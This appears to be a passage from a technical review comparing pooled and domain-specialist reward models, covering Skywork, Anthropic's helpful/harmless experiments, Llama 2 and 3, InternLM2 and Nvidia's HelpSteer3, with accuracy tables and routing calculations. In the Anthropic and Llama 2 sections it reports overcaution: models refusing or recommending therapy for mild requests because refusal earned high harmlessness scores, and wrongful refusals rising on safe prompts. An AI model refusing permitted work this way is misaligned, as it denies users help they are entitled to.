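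RightDiff, a more recent generative reward model (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has an equally uneven profile. It was trained to list the differences between two answers, decide which ones matter, and only then give a verdict. Its training data came from a pool of about 109,000 pairs, including dedicated maths and code collections. The 8-billion-parameter version has the best combined average in the paper's comparison, 81.1% across RewardBench and RM-Bench, but it leads only two of the eight domain columns, Chat Hard on RewardBench and Chat on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench maths it scores 75.9%, while JudgeLRM, another reward model built on Qwen3 8B, scores 86.4%. Chen and colleagues write that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose standard 8B version averages 94.6% on the same two benchmarks.

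None of the top 21 models in the ICLR table is labelled as a reward model for a single domain. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are pooled, and the Gemini and Claude models are general-purpose judges. This is weak evidence against specialists, because the table ranks models by their average across all six domains. A maths specialist that scored 95% on maths and 60% on each of the other domains would average 65.8%, well below the 72.5% of the lowest of the 21. Its developer would have little reason to enter it, and it would not appear among the top 21 if they did.

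### Why the rankings can't isolate pooling

The differences among pooled reward models are probably larger than the effect of pooling itself. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained their Skywork reward models on the same 26 million preference pairs, starting from several base models. On RewardBench 2, the model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 84.1, the one built on Qwen3 8B averaged 78.2, and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 61.3. Training data matters as much as model size. The best 8B reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used about 350,000 pairs and scored 72.8, 11 points below the Skywork model from the same base.

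The base model's prior training also matters. With the same preference data, Malik and colleagues got an average score of 64.9 from the raw Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8 from its instruction-tuned version. A specialist and a pooled model on a leaderboard could differ in all these ways at once, and no adjustment to the scores could separate the effects of these differences.

The Skywork results show that pooling more data isn't enough by itself. In an ablation on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. Accuracy kept rising when the team filtered the added pairs. In a smaller test, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared ways for people to check the labels. The average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair,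 search engines and other tools.

Those guidelines varied by task. Annotators had to use a search engine when a pair depended on facts, and had a language model run the code when it depended on whether a program worked. So the leading pooled model's labels are quite specialised, even though one set of weights learns from all of them. A developer who copied only the mixing of datasets would miss this specialisation.

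### The same bases with one data source or two

Malik and colleagues' own training runs hold the base model and its size fixed. They trained on two data collections, separately and together, using five bases of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The larger collection, Tulu, comes from the Allen Institute for AI's work on its Tulu 3 models, and GPT-4o labelled its pairs. The smaller one, Skywork, is an early predecessor of the collection behind Skywork-Reward-V2. Three of the bases are the same Tulu model after successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL).

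Training on both collections together gave the best average on every base model. A harder comparison for the pooled model is a system that keeps the two single-source reward models and sends each domain to the better one. Malik and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so the last column below is this reference's own calculation from their domain scores, assuming oracle routing.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both | Better single source in each domain |
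|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 67.0 |

For Llama, the Tulu data gave the better score in factuality (75.4) and precise instruction following (45.0). The Skywork data was better in maths (66.7), safety (92.0), focus (92.3) and ties (71.1). The routed average is therefore

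$$\frac{75.4 + 45.0 + 66.7 + 92.0 + 92.3 + 71.1}{6} = 73.75$$

On the four bases that descend from Llama 3.1 8B, the routed and pooled averages are within about a point of each other, and each approach wins on two. On the fifth base, Qwen, the pooled model wins by more than 6 points. The table is therefore closer to two differing results, one per model family, than to five separate replications.

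There is also a consistent pattern across domains that can't be seen in the averages. The next table, from the same calculation, compares the reward model trained on both collections with the better of the two single-source models.

| Domain | Average gain or loss from pooling, in points | Bases on which pooling won |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +2.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Precise instruction following | +2.8 | 3 of 5 |
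| Maths | −2.0 | 0 of 5 (2 level) |
| Safety | −2.3 | 1 of 5 |
| Focus | −2.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Ties | +9.1 | 5 of 5 |

Much of the pooled model's success comes from Ties, the smallest domain and the one with its own scoring rule. Without it, routing would be ahead by 2.1 points on Llama and by 1.4 on both Tulu SFT and Tulu DPO. The two designs would be almost level on Tulu RL, and the pooled model would still lead by 2.5 on Qwen. The first table therefore overstates the pooled model's value to a developer who doesn't care how a reward model spreads its scores among equally good answers. In reinforcement learning, though, arbitrary score differences between good answers push the policy towards some of them, so the gain in Ties may be useful.

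The losses in safety and focus look like interference or dilution. The Skywork data beat the Tulu data in both domains on every base, but it makes up only 23% of the combined pairs. Giving the Skywork data more weight might recover some of the lost accuracy without a second reward model. These runs didn't test that, because they combined the two collections in full.

The calculation has serious limits as evidence about specialists. The two collections are data sources, not domains, so a true specialist could do better or worse than either single-source model. The published scores already come from the best runs on the benchmark, so picking the higher of two scores in every domain gives routing a second advantage from chance. If routing instead sends factuality to the Tulu-trained model and everything else to the Skywork-trained one, its averages fall to 72.6, 68.6, 67.6, 67.3 and 65.9, in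 the order of the first table, and it wins only on Tulu SFT. Even this simpler rule comes from looking at the test results. A small gain on RewardBench 2 also may not carry over to training, since its scores track best-of-N results much better than they track PPO results.

One pair of runs suggests that model size affects whether extra data helps in every domain. When Malik and colleagues added the Skywork data to the Tulu data on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu SFT model, all six domains improved and the average rose from 66.2 to 72.2. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the same addition lowered maths by 4.4 points and factuality by 1.0. A larger model may have room for more criteria, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved in all six domains with the extra data.

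## Helpfulness and safety in the Llama reports

The labelling rules for helpfulness and safety conflict more obviously than those of most domains. Meta handled this conflict with two reward models for Llama 2 in 2023 and with a single one for Llama 3 in 2024. The case for two models goes back to an experiment that Anthropic published in 2022.

### Anthropic's mixtures of helpful and harmless data

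Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of preference pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the better of two answers. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two, which became the rejected answer in training. The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of the two sets that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%.

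Reward models trained on only helpfulness data or only safety data scored far below 50% on the other kind. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these models had learned to score the worse response higher in the other domain. For example, when a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, a model trained only on helpfulness gives its highest score to the most useful plan. Sending a prompt to the wrong specialist can therefore be worse than choosing a response at random.

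Mixing the data removed most of this problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Their average accuracy across both kinds of data stayed fairly flat over the middle range of mixtures, while smaller models had a more distinct peak. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of prompt and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

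A second experiment varied the weight on harmlessness pairs in the loss, using a dataset with about twice as many helpfulness pairs as harmlessness pairs. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Average accuracy over both domains was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with equal weights, and these values roughly cancel the imbalance in the data. This is an early case of a pooled model gaining from tuned domain weights.

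The experiment with mixtures probably overstates how much pooling hurts performance. Every mixture had 42,000 pairs, so an even mixture had only 21,000 of each kind, half of what each specialist got. A developer who has both datasets would train the pooled model on all the data.

Bai and colleagues came closer to a full comparison when they added a different skill, judging summaries. They trained one reward model on helpfulness and harmlessness data, one on human comparisons of summaries, and one on everything together. At large sizes, the combined model was as accurate on each kind of data as the model trained on that kind alone. Mixing domains therefore does not always cause interference. In these experiments, interference appeared where the labelling rules conflicted.

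Some of the safety problems came from the labels. Many of Anthropic's early policies overreacted to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that refusing is an easy way to get a high harmlessness score. Their crowdworkers had marked only the more harmful answer in each pair, so the data never showed what an excellent response to a dangerous request looks like. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed this. A separate safety model trained on the same pairs would probably have rewarded the same refusals.

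### Meta's reasons and data for two models

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) cite Anthropic's experiment as their reason for training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They argue that a single model may struggle to do well on both because the two aims sometimes trade off. It would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as rank the answers.

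The citation supports only part of this argument, because Bai and colleagues found a trade-off that shrank as models grew. Llama 2's reward models started from Meta's chat models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's pooled models had performed well in that size range.

Meta collected about 1.4 million preference pairs under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Safety annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers and then chose the safer answer, which avoided the gap in Anthropic's labels. They also recorded whether each answer was safe. Only the chosen answer was safe in 18% of the safety pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%, so more than four fifths of the pairs required a finer judgement than safe or unsafe.

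The two training mixtures overlapped:

- The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety pairs and Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture.
- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness pairs, plus equal parts sampled from Meta's safety pairs and from open-source datasets.

Touvron and colleagues found that including 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training mixture was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe. This makes sense because the better of two safe answers is often the more helpful one. Anthropic's pure helpfulness models scored below chance on safety, but Meta's helpfulness model did not, probably because its training mixture included safety pairs.

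### How each model did on the other's domain

Touvron and colleagues tested both reward models on held-out pairs from Meta and on public datasets. The rows for clear pairs cover only pairs where annotators rated the chosen answer "significantly better". All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Safety, all pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta Safety, clear pairs | 94.3 | 89.9 |
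| Meta Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Meta Helpfulness, clear pairs | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 55.4 | 72.0 |
| OpenAI summaries | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| Stanford Reddit replies | 65.2 | 80.0 |

Each model scores higher in its own domain, but the helpfulness model performs better overall. It trails the safety model by 1.7 points on Meta's safety pairs, while the safety model trails it by 7.0 points on Meta's helpfulness pairs and by far more on some of the public sets.

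Touvron and colleagues suggest that each model may do best in its own domain because the tension between helpfulness and safety confuses a reward model during training. The table can't establish this, because each model had trained on more data from its own domain and would probably have done best there even if the aims never conflicted. An appendix describes answers that one model scored high and the other low. These scores confirm that the two models had learned different standards, but not that one model couldn't learn both.

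The missing comparison is a reward model trained on all the pairs in balanced proportions. Without it, the results show that the models specialised but give no measure of what pooling would have cost. (Controlled experiments covered later in this report train both designs on the same data.)

Part of the safety model's lead also came from a different loss. Meta added a term that trained the model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and this alone raised accuracy on the safety set from 63.7% to 64.5%. A pooled model could use the same term on its safety pairs. The difference in data and all other factors account for the remaining 0.9 points of the 1.7-point lead.

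A gap of 0.9 points may be noise. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches of annotations. If half of these pairs concerned safety, the standard error of one model's score would be about 0.6 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired error would be similar, so the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors.

The averages understate the safety model's advantage on the cases that matter most. On safety pairs where one answer was clearly better, the safety model was wrong 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1%. The average gap is smaller because many pairs were close calls. When annotators said that one answer was only negligibly better or that they were unsure, both models were right about 55% of the time.

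### The break-even point for Llama 2

To apply the routed-accuracy formula to Llama 2, take equal numbers of helpfulness and safety prompts, with the helpfulness model as the single alternative. Under oracle routing, the two models average $(64.5 + 63.2)/2 = 63.85$. The helpfulness model alone averages $(62.8 + 63.2)/2 = 63.0$. If every prompt went to the wrong model, accuracy would be $(62.8 + 56.2)/2 = 59.5$. The break-even error rate is therefore

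$$e^* = \frac{63.85 - 63.0}{63.85 - 59.5} \approx 0.195$$

The advantage is only 0.85 points, though a router could misdirect almost 20% of prompts before it disappeared. On clear pairs the advantage grows to 2.2 points, but the break-even rate for misdirected prompts is almost the same, at 21%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal shares, which is unrealistic for a chat assistant. If one prompt in ten concerns safety, oracle routing gains 0.17 points and the break-even rate falls to 2.6%. Sending a safety prompt to the helpfulness model also lowers accuracy far less than the reverse mistake, so if accuracy is the only concern, the router should favour the helpfulness model when the prompt type is unclear. A developer may still prefer the safety model in those cases, because an unsafe answer can do more harm than an unhelpful one.

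These figures overstate the advantage of the two-model design, because the helpfulness model is a poor substitute for a pooled model. If a balanced pooled model had scored 64.0 on safety and 63.0 on helpfulness, the advantage with equal shares would shrink to 0.35 points and the break-even rate to 8%.

### Combining two scores during PPO

Meta's actual system didn't rely on a router alone. The developers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. Each reward model's output passed through the sigmoid function, which puts it between 0 and 1. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, the combined score was

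$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Answers to tagged prompts always got the safety score. Answers to untagged prompts got the helpfulness score unless the safety model rated them as dangerous, in which case they got the safety score instead. Answers to untagged prompts therefore had to be scored by both models.

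The threshold of 0.15 caught only the more obvious cases. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If a dangerous prompt lacked a tag, the override would miss many of the unsafe answers to it. A fixed threshold also requires a safety score with a stable zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. Meta's extra safety term helps because it trains the model to score unsafe answers below 0.5. The share of unsafe answers scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4% when Meta added the term.

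Before using $R_c$ in PPO, Touvron and colleagues reversed the sigmoid with the logit function, $\ln\big(R_c/(1-R_c)\big)$, and then whitened the results, shifting and rescaling them to a standard mean and spread. They found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose an untagged prompt gets these three answers (the scores are invented):

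| Answer | $R_s$ | $R_h$ | Score used | After logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Detailed but unsafe | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Safe but useless | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

The override works on the detailed answer, which would otherwise have scored 2.94. But the unsafe answer still scores higher than the useless one, because the rule puts a safety score and a helpfulness score on the same scale. Whitening can't change the order, since it happens after the rule combines the two kinds of score. Here the problem of separate zero points and spreads affects the ranking of answers to a single prompt.

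Having two reward models didn't prevent overcaution either. Touvron and colleagues increased the amount of safety data in six steps, from none to about 100,000 samples, while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness samples. The policy's average helpfulness score stayed level, but the policy wrongly refused more often. Wrongful refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, and were much more frequent on 210 prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

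### A system prompt for each domain

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, criticises the Llama 2 design because extra reward models add computation and slow training. It proposes a conditional reward model instead, a single model that receives a different system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) for each kind of preference. The developers trained it on up to 2.4 million preference pairs from domains including dialogue, summarisation, poetry, coding and maths.

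During PPO, the training system adds the system prompt for the relevant domain just before the reward model scores an answer. The policy never receives this system prompt. The design still needs domain labels, so something must still do the router's job, but a wrong label now gives the wrong instructions to a model trained on every domain. In principle, this should do less damage than sending the answer to a specialist that was never trained on that domain.

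The developers also changed the loss to stop easy pairs from dominating a large mixed dataset. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct order, the loss on a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)^{2} \log P$$

A pair the model ranks wrongly keeps its full loss. In the Rayleigh-scattering example, where $P$ was 0.82, the loss multiplier is about 0.13. Another term keeps scores between −5 and 5, which reduces the need to retune PPO when a new reward model's scores have a different spread.

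To test the system prompts, the developers trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on mixed data with and without them:

| Test set | Without system prompts | With system prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (base) | 73.3 | 75.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful (online) | 64.5 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless (base) | 72.5 | 73.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.3 | 75.4 | 7.1 |
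| Stanford Reddit replies | 69.2 | 75.8 | 6.5 |
| PRM800K maths | 72.1 | 77.2 | 5.1 |

The average gain is 4.0 points, larger than most of the differences between designs seen so far. But the gain is smallest on harmlessness, where the conflict between labelling rules should be worst. This may be because a dangerous request already makes clear which standard applies, so the system prompt adds little. Ordinary questions don't reveal whether the label came from a crowdworker or a Reddit community, and the system prompt may supply that information. In that case, some of the gain comes from identifying the data source and would not carry over to new users' prompts.

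Even without system prompts, the mixed model scored 72.5% on harmlessness. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model in the same comparison, scored 75.0% on helpfulness but only 37.0% on harmlessness, a reversal like the one Bai and colleagues found two years earlier. The InternLM2 developers didn't train separate specialists on their 2.4 million pairs, so their results show that system prompts identifying the domain improve a pooled model, but not whether it performs as well as specialists.

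### One reward model for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a single reward model "covering different capabilities". General English made up 82% of the preference comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. The breakdown doesn't list safety separately, so it doesn't show how much of the earlier safety model's function the new reward model took over.

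For Llama 3, Meta also dropped the margin term from the Llama 2 loss. The Llama 2 loss on a pair was $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$, the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin $m$ that required a wider gap between the two scores when annotators expressed a stronger preference. In a test on the helpfulness model, a small margin raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. The Llama 3 team removed the term because its benefit diminished as the data grew.

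That explains the simpler loss, but the team gives no reason for replacing separate reward models with a single one and reports no comparison between the designs. It names managing complexity as a general goal and cites that goal to explain its choice of a simple training procedure. The same goal may explain the single reward model, but that is an inference.

Llama 3's developers also used the reward model differently. They tried PPO but chose direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without reward scores. They found that it needed less compute and worked better, especially for following precise instructions. They used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers to each prompt, and those answers became training examples. This best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so differences in scale between domains hardly matter.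 The team also filtered data by keeping examples with scores in the top quarter, which does depend on the scale across prompts.

The Llama 3 team did not rely on the main reward model alone in every domain. For maths, it trained separate models to judge final outcomes and individual reasoning steps, and used them to remove training examples with faulty reasoning. For code, it ran generated programs against tests and had earlier Llama 3 models grade answers for correctness and style. The team made the main reward model by averaging the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

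Meta's later publications don't show whether one pooled reward model works better than several specialists. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public information, describes a return to online reinforcement learning between light rounds of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. *Llama 4*, a page of notes that quotes Meta's announcement, reports that mixing prompts from several capabilities in each training batch improved maths, reasoning and coding. A developer can mix prompts this way with one reward model or several.

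*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, published a year after Llama 3, is a clearer sign that Meta hasn't given up on separate models. The system has one reward model for helpfulness, one for safety, and a third that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "love" reaction. It combines all three with a method called Mixture of Judges. The third model learns from production traffic, where each answer either has a love reaction or doesn't, rather than from preference pairs. The models therefore differ in the type of feedback they learn from as well as in their aim.

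## General, STEM and code data in the Nemotron reports

The Llama reports don't compare Meta's two reward models with a pooled one. Nvidia came closer to that comparison in 2025, when it trained reward models from one base model on general, science, code and multilingual preference pairs, both separately and in combination. The same data now helps train the reward model for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 language models.

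### From HelpSteer2 to HelpSteer3

Nvidia's 2024 reward models were trained on HelpSteer2, a small set of human judgements on general English prompts. The version with preference labels has 9,125 pairs and leaves out coding prompts. One of the models, Nemotron-4 340B Reward, still had the best code score in the 2024 RM-Bench results. Its 340 billion parameters are probably the main reason, but a reward model evidently doesn't need preference pairs about code to judge code comparatively well.

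HelpSteer3, which Wang and colleagues released in 2025, is more than four times as large. It has 40,476 pairs in four subsets (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics):

| Subset | Pairs | Share | Source of prompts | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | WildChat | Scale AI, no specialist requirement |
| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | WildChat | Scale AI, degree in a relevant subject |
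| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | ShareGPT | Scale AI, work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | ShareGPT | Translated, fluency in the language |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots, and the companies Scale AI and Translated supplied the annotators. For each prompt, two of 17 language models each wrote an answer. Three to five annotators then rated each pair on a scale from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. They also removed unsafe prompts, so HelpSteer3 has no safety data.

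The subsets differ in their annotators and instructions as well as their subject. The multilingual pairs came from a different company, whose annotators more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The coding annotators had an extra instruction to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style.

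### Nine reward models from one base

Wang and colleagues started every scalar reward model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and used a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the annotators' preference. They trained each model for one pass through its data and searched over the same three learning rates. They trained on each of the four subsets alone, on every combination of three, and on all four together.

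They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Each JudgeBench question has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the reward model has to score the correct one higher. The published percentages fit a test of 350 questions, with 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. The overall JudgeBench score weights every question equally, while the overall RM-Bench score is the average of its four domain scores.

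| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench coding | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 71.9 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 59.5 | 69.7 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 70.9 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 94.3 | 78.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| Code | 8,857 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 89.8 | 73.5 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 59.5 | 69.4 |
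| General, STEM, code | 32,413 | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 79.9 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| General, code, multilingual | 35,558 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 66.6 | 93.4 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| General, STEM, multilingual | 31,619 | 67.7 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 88.0 | 76.6 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| STEM, code, multilingual | 21,838 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 66.2 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| All four | 40,476 | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 68.9 |

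The pair counts are for the released data. Wang and colleagues trained on somewhat fewer pairs because they dropped ties and held out 5% for validation.

### A code specialist that scores badly on code

Of the nine models, the code specialist has the second-lowest score on RM-Bench code and the lowest on JudgeBench coding. It trails the model trained on general, STEM and code data by 3.8 points on RM-Bench code and 11.9 points on JudgeBench coding. It also trails the STEM specialist on both tests, although that model was trained on about half as many pairs, none of them from the code subset.

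The other models show a similar pattern. The five trained with the code subset average 66.7% on RM-Bench code, and so do the four trained without it. Models trained with the STEM subset average 67.7% on the same test, compared with 65.5% for those trained without it. STEM pairs also seem to help on JudgeBench coding, where models trained with them answered an average of 28.4 of the 42 questions correctly, compared with 24.8 for the others.

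Wang and colleagues attribute the code specialist's low scores to a mismatch between its labels and the tests. Both benchmarks take their coding problems from collections where correctness is the only criterion for the better answer. Many of the correct programs in RM-Bench have few comments, as is typical of competition code. The HelpSteer3 annotators rewarded comments and readable style as well as correctness. A reward model that learned their standard would sometimes score a well-presented wrong program above a bare correct one.

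Results on answers of different styles support this explanation. RM-Bench's easy comparisons are the reverse of its hard ones, so the correct answer has the more elaborate style. The table below lists each specialist's scores on these comparisons and the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers in its training data.

| Specialist | Extra length of preferred answers | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons | Gap |
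|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4 | 67.5 | 22.9 |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6 | 70.1 | 20.5 |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |

The code specialist has the best easy score and the worst hard score of all nine models. The annotators of its training data used words about length and detail in 38% of their written reasons, the highest share for any subset. But both scores cover all of RM-Bench, and maths supplies the most prompts. A more direct test would score the code specialist on coding pairs written in the same style. If it did as well as the other models there, its problem would be its labelling standard, not a weaker ability to judge code.

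The explanation doesn't account for all of the results. The code specialist got 114 of JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions right, more than any other scalar model in the table. It also tied for the best JudgeBench maths score.

The 11.9-point gap on JudgeBench coding is also less certain than it looks, because it amounts to 28 correct answers against 23. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if the model trained on general, STEM and code data got all of the specialist's 23 right and five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, there would be a 2/32 chance, or about 6%, of all five disagreements going the same way, which misses the usual 5% level. On RM-Bench code, a single model's score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 3.8-point gap isn't conclusive either. The results give no reason to expect a gain from a code specialist trained on these labels, but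 they don't show that it is worse.

### Three specialists against one pooled model

The model trained on general, STEM and code data meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison with the specialists in those three domains. All four models have the same base model and size and were tuned with the same search over learning rates, and the pooled model was trained on the specialists' combined data. Wang and colleagues didn't score the three specialists as a routed system, but that score can be calculated from their published results.

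On RM-Bench, the natural assignment sends chat to the general specialist, maths to the STEM specialist and code to the code specialist. No specialist has safety data, so the general one takes safety as well. The average is

$$\frac{71.9 + 79.9 + 65.5 + 93.5}{4} = 77.7$$

The pooled model averages 79.9. On JudgeBench, the general specialist handles knowledge and reasoning, and the three specialists together answer 238 questions correctly (98 + 75 + 42 + 23). The pooled model answers 258 correctly, a lead of 5.7 points. The specialists' total assumes oracle routing, so a real router would probably widen the gap.

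Maths gives the clearest evidence that pooling helped. The pooled model scores 84.5% on RM-Bench maths, while the general and STEM specialists score 79.8% and 79.9%. With 529 maths prompts, the 4.6-point gap over the STEM specialist is nearly three standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. The experiment has no pooled model trained on a smaller random sample, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the larger number of pairs and how much from their variety.

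Choosing the best specialist for each domain after seeing the scores raises the RM-Bench average to 78.7, still below the pooled model. On JudgeBench, the same method gets 264 questions right, six more than the pooled model, but it assigns knowledge and maths questions to the code specialist and coding questions to the STEM specialist. A developer would have no reason to pick that assignment in advance.

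The comparison leaves out two designs that could change the outcome. A code specialist trained on correctness labels might beat the pooled model on these tests. The pooled model used the subsets in their original proportions, and tuning those proportions might improve it.

### Adding the multilingual data

Adding the multilingual pairs as a fourth subset lowered the pooled model's RM-Bench score from 79.9 to 78.5 and its JudgeBench score from 73.7 to 68.9. On JudgeBench, the four-subset model got 17 fewer questions right, with 12 fewer on knowledge, 7 fewer on reasoning and 2 more on coding. Removing any one of the four subsets gives a higher JudgeBench score than keeping them all.

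Training on the multilingual pairs alone gave the best RM-Bench score of the nine models, even though RM-Bench is in English, so the pairs aren't poor training data. Wang and colleagues explain this score by comparing how the multilingual specialist and the general, STEM and code model respond to length and formatting. Each row below has a different combination of styles for the right and wrong answers.

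| Right answer | Wrong answer | General, STEM and code model | Multilingual specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Short | Long | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| Short | Long with Markdown | 54.9 | 76.7 |
| Long | Long | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Long | Long with Markdown | 75.8 | 79.8 |

The models are almost equally accurate when both answers have the same style. When the wrong answer is longer, accuracy falls by 24.8 points for the general, STEM and code model and by 6.4 points for the multilingual specialist. Most of the specialist's advantage therefore comes from being less biased towards longer answers.

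Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference in behaviour can explain why the full combination did worse. Annotators favoured longer answers more strongly in the three English subsets than in the multilingual one, so a model trained on all four receives conflicting evidence about how much length should count. The interference comes from differences in annotators' habits rather than from a conflict between the skills needed for English and other languages.

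The full combination kept most of the length bias. It scored 71.9% on hard comparisons, against 71.1% for the model without multilingual data and 80.0% for the multilingual specialist. Its score on easy comparisons fell from 92.1% to 89.4%, so it lost some of the benefit of favouring long answers without becoming much more accurate where that bias hurts. The loss function may have contributed, since it gives less weight to the mild preferences common in the multilingual subset. A developer could test this by raising that subset's weight.

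The 1.4-point drop on RM-Bench is about one standard error. The 4.9-point drop on JudgeBench is about two by the same rule of thumb, so it is harder to dismiss, though with nine models and two benchmarks there are many opportunities for a gap of that size to appear by chance.

The additional pairs in HelpSteer3 brought surprisingly little improvement over HelpSteer2, Nvidia's earlier dataset. A scalar model trained on HelpSteer2 from the Llama 3.3 base also used for HelpSteer3 scored 77.3 on RM-Bench and 68.6 on JudgeBench. Training on all of HelpSteer3 instead raised these scores by only 1.2 and 0.3 points, while training on it without the multilingual subset raised them by 2.6 and 5.1. Nvidia's earlier 70B reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 from the older Llama 3.1 base, scored 70.7 and 66.9. Comparing Nvidia's successive reward models therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of better data,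 because the base and method also changed.

### Generative models and the full pool

Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which lost much less from adding the multilingual data.

| Training data | Scalar, RM-Bench | Generative, RM-Bench | Scalar, JudgeBench | Generative, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, STEM, code | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
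| All four | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

Adding the multilingual pairs left the generative model's RM-Bench score almost unchanged and raised its JudgeBench score by 1.7 points, or six questions. That rise is too small to establish a benefit from full pooling, but the generative model showed nothing like the scalar model's 17-question loss. Its number of correct JudgeBench coding answers did fall, from 36 to 32, despite the higher overall score.

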